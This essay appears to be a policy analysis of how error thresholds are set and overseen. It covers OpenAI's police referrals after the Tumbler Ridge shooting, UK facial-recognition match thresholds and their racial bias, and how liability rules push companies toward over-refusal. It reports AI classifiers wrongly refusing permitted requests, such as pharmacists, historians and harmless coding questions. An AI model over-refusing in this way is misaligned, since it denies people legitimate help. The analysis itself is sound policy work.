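In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees looked at the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). They concluded that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but that any planning for violence wasn't credible and imminent enough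 to justify a referral to the police.

In this case, the software had one threshold for sending an account to staff, and staff had another for calling the police. The software flagged the shooter's account, so a stricter setting wouldn't have changed the outcome. The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT, because the shooter had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

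OpenAI has since lowered its standard for referrals. Staff can now refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company found it today. She also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of the software that detects violence.

It is easier to write criteria that catch one known case than to work out how many people they would also catch who write about violence but never hurt anyone. If a product had 500 million users and the new criteria wrongly referred one in a million of them to the police each quarter, that would be 500 mistaken reports. Each could do far more harm than a refused question, because it might bring armed officers to someone's home.

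Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) relays OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which OpenAI did not break down. The total doesn't show how many referrals were justified or how many dangerous users staff decided not to refer. OpenAI could estimate part of the new criteria's effect by applying them to accounts it had already banned, then publish how many more it would have referred.

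OpenAI chose both thresholds, and nobody outside the company had to approve them. Outside checking was also weak. The minister learned how referrals worked by summoning executives to Ottawa, and one person quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* objected that it shouldn't take such a meeting to understand companies' safety policies. Global News asked exactly when OpenAI had changed its criteria and didn't get an answer. The date matters because O'Leary's letter places the work on the criteria "several months" before late February. If the new standard was in place before the shooting, a review of recently banned accounts could have led OpenAI to report the shooter's account in time.

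Courts may decide who pays. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts eight claims under California law and notes that no court has applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company. The province sued without an important piece of evidence, the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history, which its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

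Lawmakers could respond by requiring companies to report more users to the police. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for openness instead. That seems the better first step, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its current standard leads it to report harmless users or miss dangerous ones. But publishing those figures won't by itself protect anyone if the standard is bad, so a regulator would eventually need the power to act on the figures.

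### The police and the face-match threshold

British police had a dispute about a numerical threshold, the minimum similarity score a photo needs for face-matching software to return it as a match. The software can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. A false positive puts the wrong person on the list of possible suspects, and a false negative leaves out the right one.

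The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured both errors using photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. In searches for people who weren't in the database, a threshold of 0.8 produced very unequal false positives:

| Person in the photo | Searches that returned a wrong match at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
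| Black women | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% |

At 0.9 there were no false positives for anyone, but the software found the right person in 91.9% of searches, down from 99.9% with no threshold. It also missed some groups more than others, finding 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. The higher threshold therefore removed the inequality in false positives in this test but left one in missed matches. A false positive harms someone in the custody database, while a missed match mostly harms the victim of the crime.

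Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month.

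At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, that fall means roughly 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. How much this matters depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. If the higher threshold worked as well as 0.9 did in the laboratory, the right person was in the database in only about 15% of searches, and most of the matches at the old setting were wrong. But the volunteers' photos were generally good, and a blurred image from a security camera may get a low score even when the match is correct. In that case, the forces might have lost many real suspects. The published figures don't separate correct leads from wrong ones, so they can't settle the dispute.

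The Home Office (the UK's interior ministry) and the police chiefs wouldn't tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the operational setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of test searches in which that person was in the database. At 0.9, it did so in only about 92%, so the current threshold must be lower than 0.9.

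The ministry's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer both check each possible match and have to find other evidence before acting on it. By November 2025, forces hadn't reported any wrongful arrests from these searches. But nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match, and a person on the list is unlikely to learn why officers came to see them.

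Several public bodies might have checked the threshold. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, but complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the previous week. Preston, Lowe and colleagues, writing on behalf of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that police had started using the technology without adequate safeguards.

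The courts have given police forces some responsibility for checking their suppliers' software. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police hadn't done enough to satisfy itself that its live facial recognition software was unbiased. By similar reasoning, a British public body that screens people's questions with a developer's classifier might have to find out whether the classifier wrongly refuses some groups more than others.

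In November 2026, the government announced an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the law will require independent tests for bias, and that in extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court order to stop a force from using a system. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog will have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The watchdog would therefore serve as an outside checker with a limited veto, but the announcement doesn't settle who will choose match thresholds. A replacement for the biased software will be available to forces from 2027, though the Home Office had expected it to be in operation during 2026.

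### What publication, appeals and tests can fix

Police are more open about live facial recognition. A government record, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists the threshold for each operation, so anyone can ask why it was chosen. During one three-day operation at Holyhead, the system ran at 0.64, scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts. Biometric Update notes that the National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64, but that police can choose a lower setting without a judge's approval. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some forces use 0.6.

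POST reports that at a threshold of 0.6, ten of the 2,077 alerts that London's Metropolitan Police received in 2024–25 were wrong. The false positive rate was 0.0003% of faces scanned, which implies that the cameras scanned over three million.

Publishing both error rates at the current setting, broken down by subject and by group of users, would be much more informative than publishing only the threshold. A score of 0.4 on one classifier isn't comparable to a score of 0.4 on another, and knowing the threshold may help attackers slightly. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that error rates help organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve a human reviewer. They also point to evidence that openness has reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. OpenAI's model card for its child-abuse image classifier shows that a company can publish such figures even for a very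 sensitive subject.

A dated log of changes would take even less work. In each entry, the company could state whether it had changed the threshold, the classifier or the policy, and how it expected the rates of false positives and false negatives to change. With such a log, Global News would have had its answer, LG could have learned why Microsoft's filter started letting LG's test questions through, and the public would have known that the police raised a threshold and lowered it again a month later. A developer could delay entries about a new jailbreak until it had fixed the vulnerability.

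Appeals work best for people who know that a system has made a decision about them. Chatbot users know when they have been refused, and each successful appeal also gives the developer a confirmed false positive. But someone whose custody photo appears in a list of possible matches doesn't know it, and a user whom OpenAI has reported may find out only when the police arrive. Nobody will appeal on behalf of the victim of a missed harm. Even people who know about a decision may have no standing to challenge it, as the Republican National Committee found when it sued over Gmail's spam filter without claiming to be a user. Somebody has to review a random sample of decisions to find errors that the affected people can't see.

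Independent tests can find errors that nobody complains about, but it matters who receives the results. The National Physical Laboratory did its job well, yet the Home Office and the police knew about the bias for over a year before the regulator did. A law could require testers to send their findings to the regulator and the customer on the same day.

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which independent outsiders review. Such a review can assess whether the company's reasoning is sound without measuring how often its classifiers refuse pharmacists. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a badly placed threshold. To check the threshold itself, the auditor would need to test the system at its live settings with harmful and harmless requests that the developer hasn't seen.

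### Does punishing only missed harms cause over-refusal?

The cost rule gives a conditional answer. Suppose a missed harm is again 500 times as bad as a wrongful refusal for society as a whole, so the right threshold is about 0.2%. A company that cares only about its own losses will choose a threshold based on the share of each cost that it has to bear:

| Share of harm from misses that the company bears | Share of harm from wrongful refusals that it bears | Threshold it would choose |
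|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 20% | about 4% |
| 100% | 20% | about 0.04% |

The first two rows give the same threshold because only the ratio of the two error costs matters. A company can choose well without paying the full cost of its errors, as long as it pays the same share of both kinds. The third row could describe a company that loses some customers when it refuses them but rarely pays when a stranger gets hurt. Its threshold is much too lenient, and making it liable for missed harms would improve its choice at first. But if it becomes fully liable for missed harms and pays nothing extra for refusals, it ends up in the last row, with a threshold five times too strict.

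OpenAI's behaviour after Tumbler Ridge is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove it. On October 30, less than six weeks after British Columbia sued, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators. Bot Mutiny reports that these limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. A historian of school shootings will get the same limited answers as a teenager who admires the attackers. A company that expected to be blamed for the next shooting, but not for unhelpful answers to historians, would probably make the same change. But OpenAI may also have good evidence that such details encourage imitators, and it was under political as well as legal pressure.

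Anthropic faced a similar imbalance when the export controls followed a single reported bypass, and its fix flagged harmless coding requests more often. The police case went the other way. Forces noticed they had lost leads and complained within weeks, while most people who had appeared in the results by mistake didn't know. In each case, the threshold moved in the direction favored by the people who could see an error.

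Liability for misses can also make a system too lenient if that liability depends on what the company knew. British Columbia's case relies heavily on OpenAI having flagged the shooter's account. If companies owe a duty only for users they have flagged, they can reduce their legal risk by flagging fewer people or not having staff read the conversations. Courts could avoid this by asking what a reasonable company would have detected, but they would then have to judge the detection threshold as well as the decision not to call the police.

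Making companies pay for wrongful refusals is difficult because each refusal usually does too little damage to justify a lawsuit. A regulator could instead fine a developer whose wrongful refusals exceed a published limit for any major profession, or require automatic refunds when a review finds that a blocked request was harmless. Large customers could write similar penalties into their contracts, although this wouldn't help individual users, such as a lone pharmacist.

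Another option is to limit a company's liability for missed harms if it has measured and published its rates of missed harms and wrongful refusals, and justified the balance between them. Ofcom's codes work somewhat like this, since a service that follows them counts as complying with the related duties under the Online Safety Act. The protection would encourage developers to publish error rates they might otherwise hide for fear of lawsuits. It would also leave some victims with nobody to sue, even where the company's justification was thorough but wrong. Developers could pay into a fund to compensate those victims. If their contributions depended on independently measured rates of both errors, they would still pay more for a badly placed threshold.
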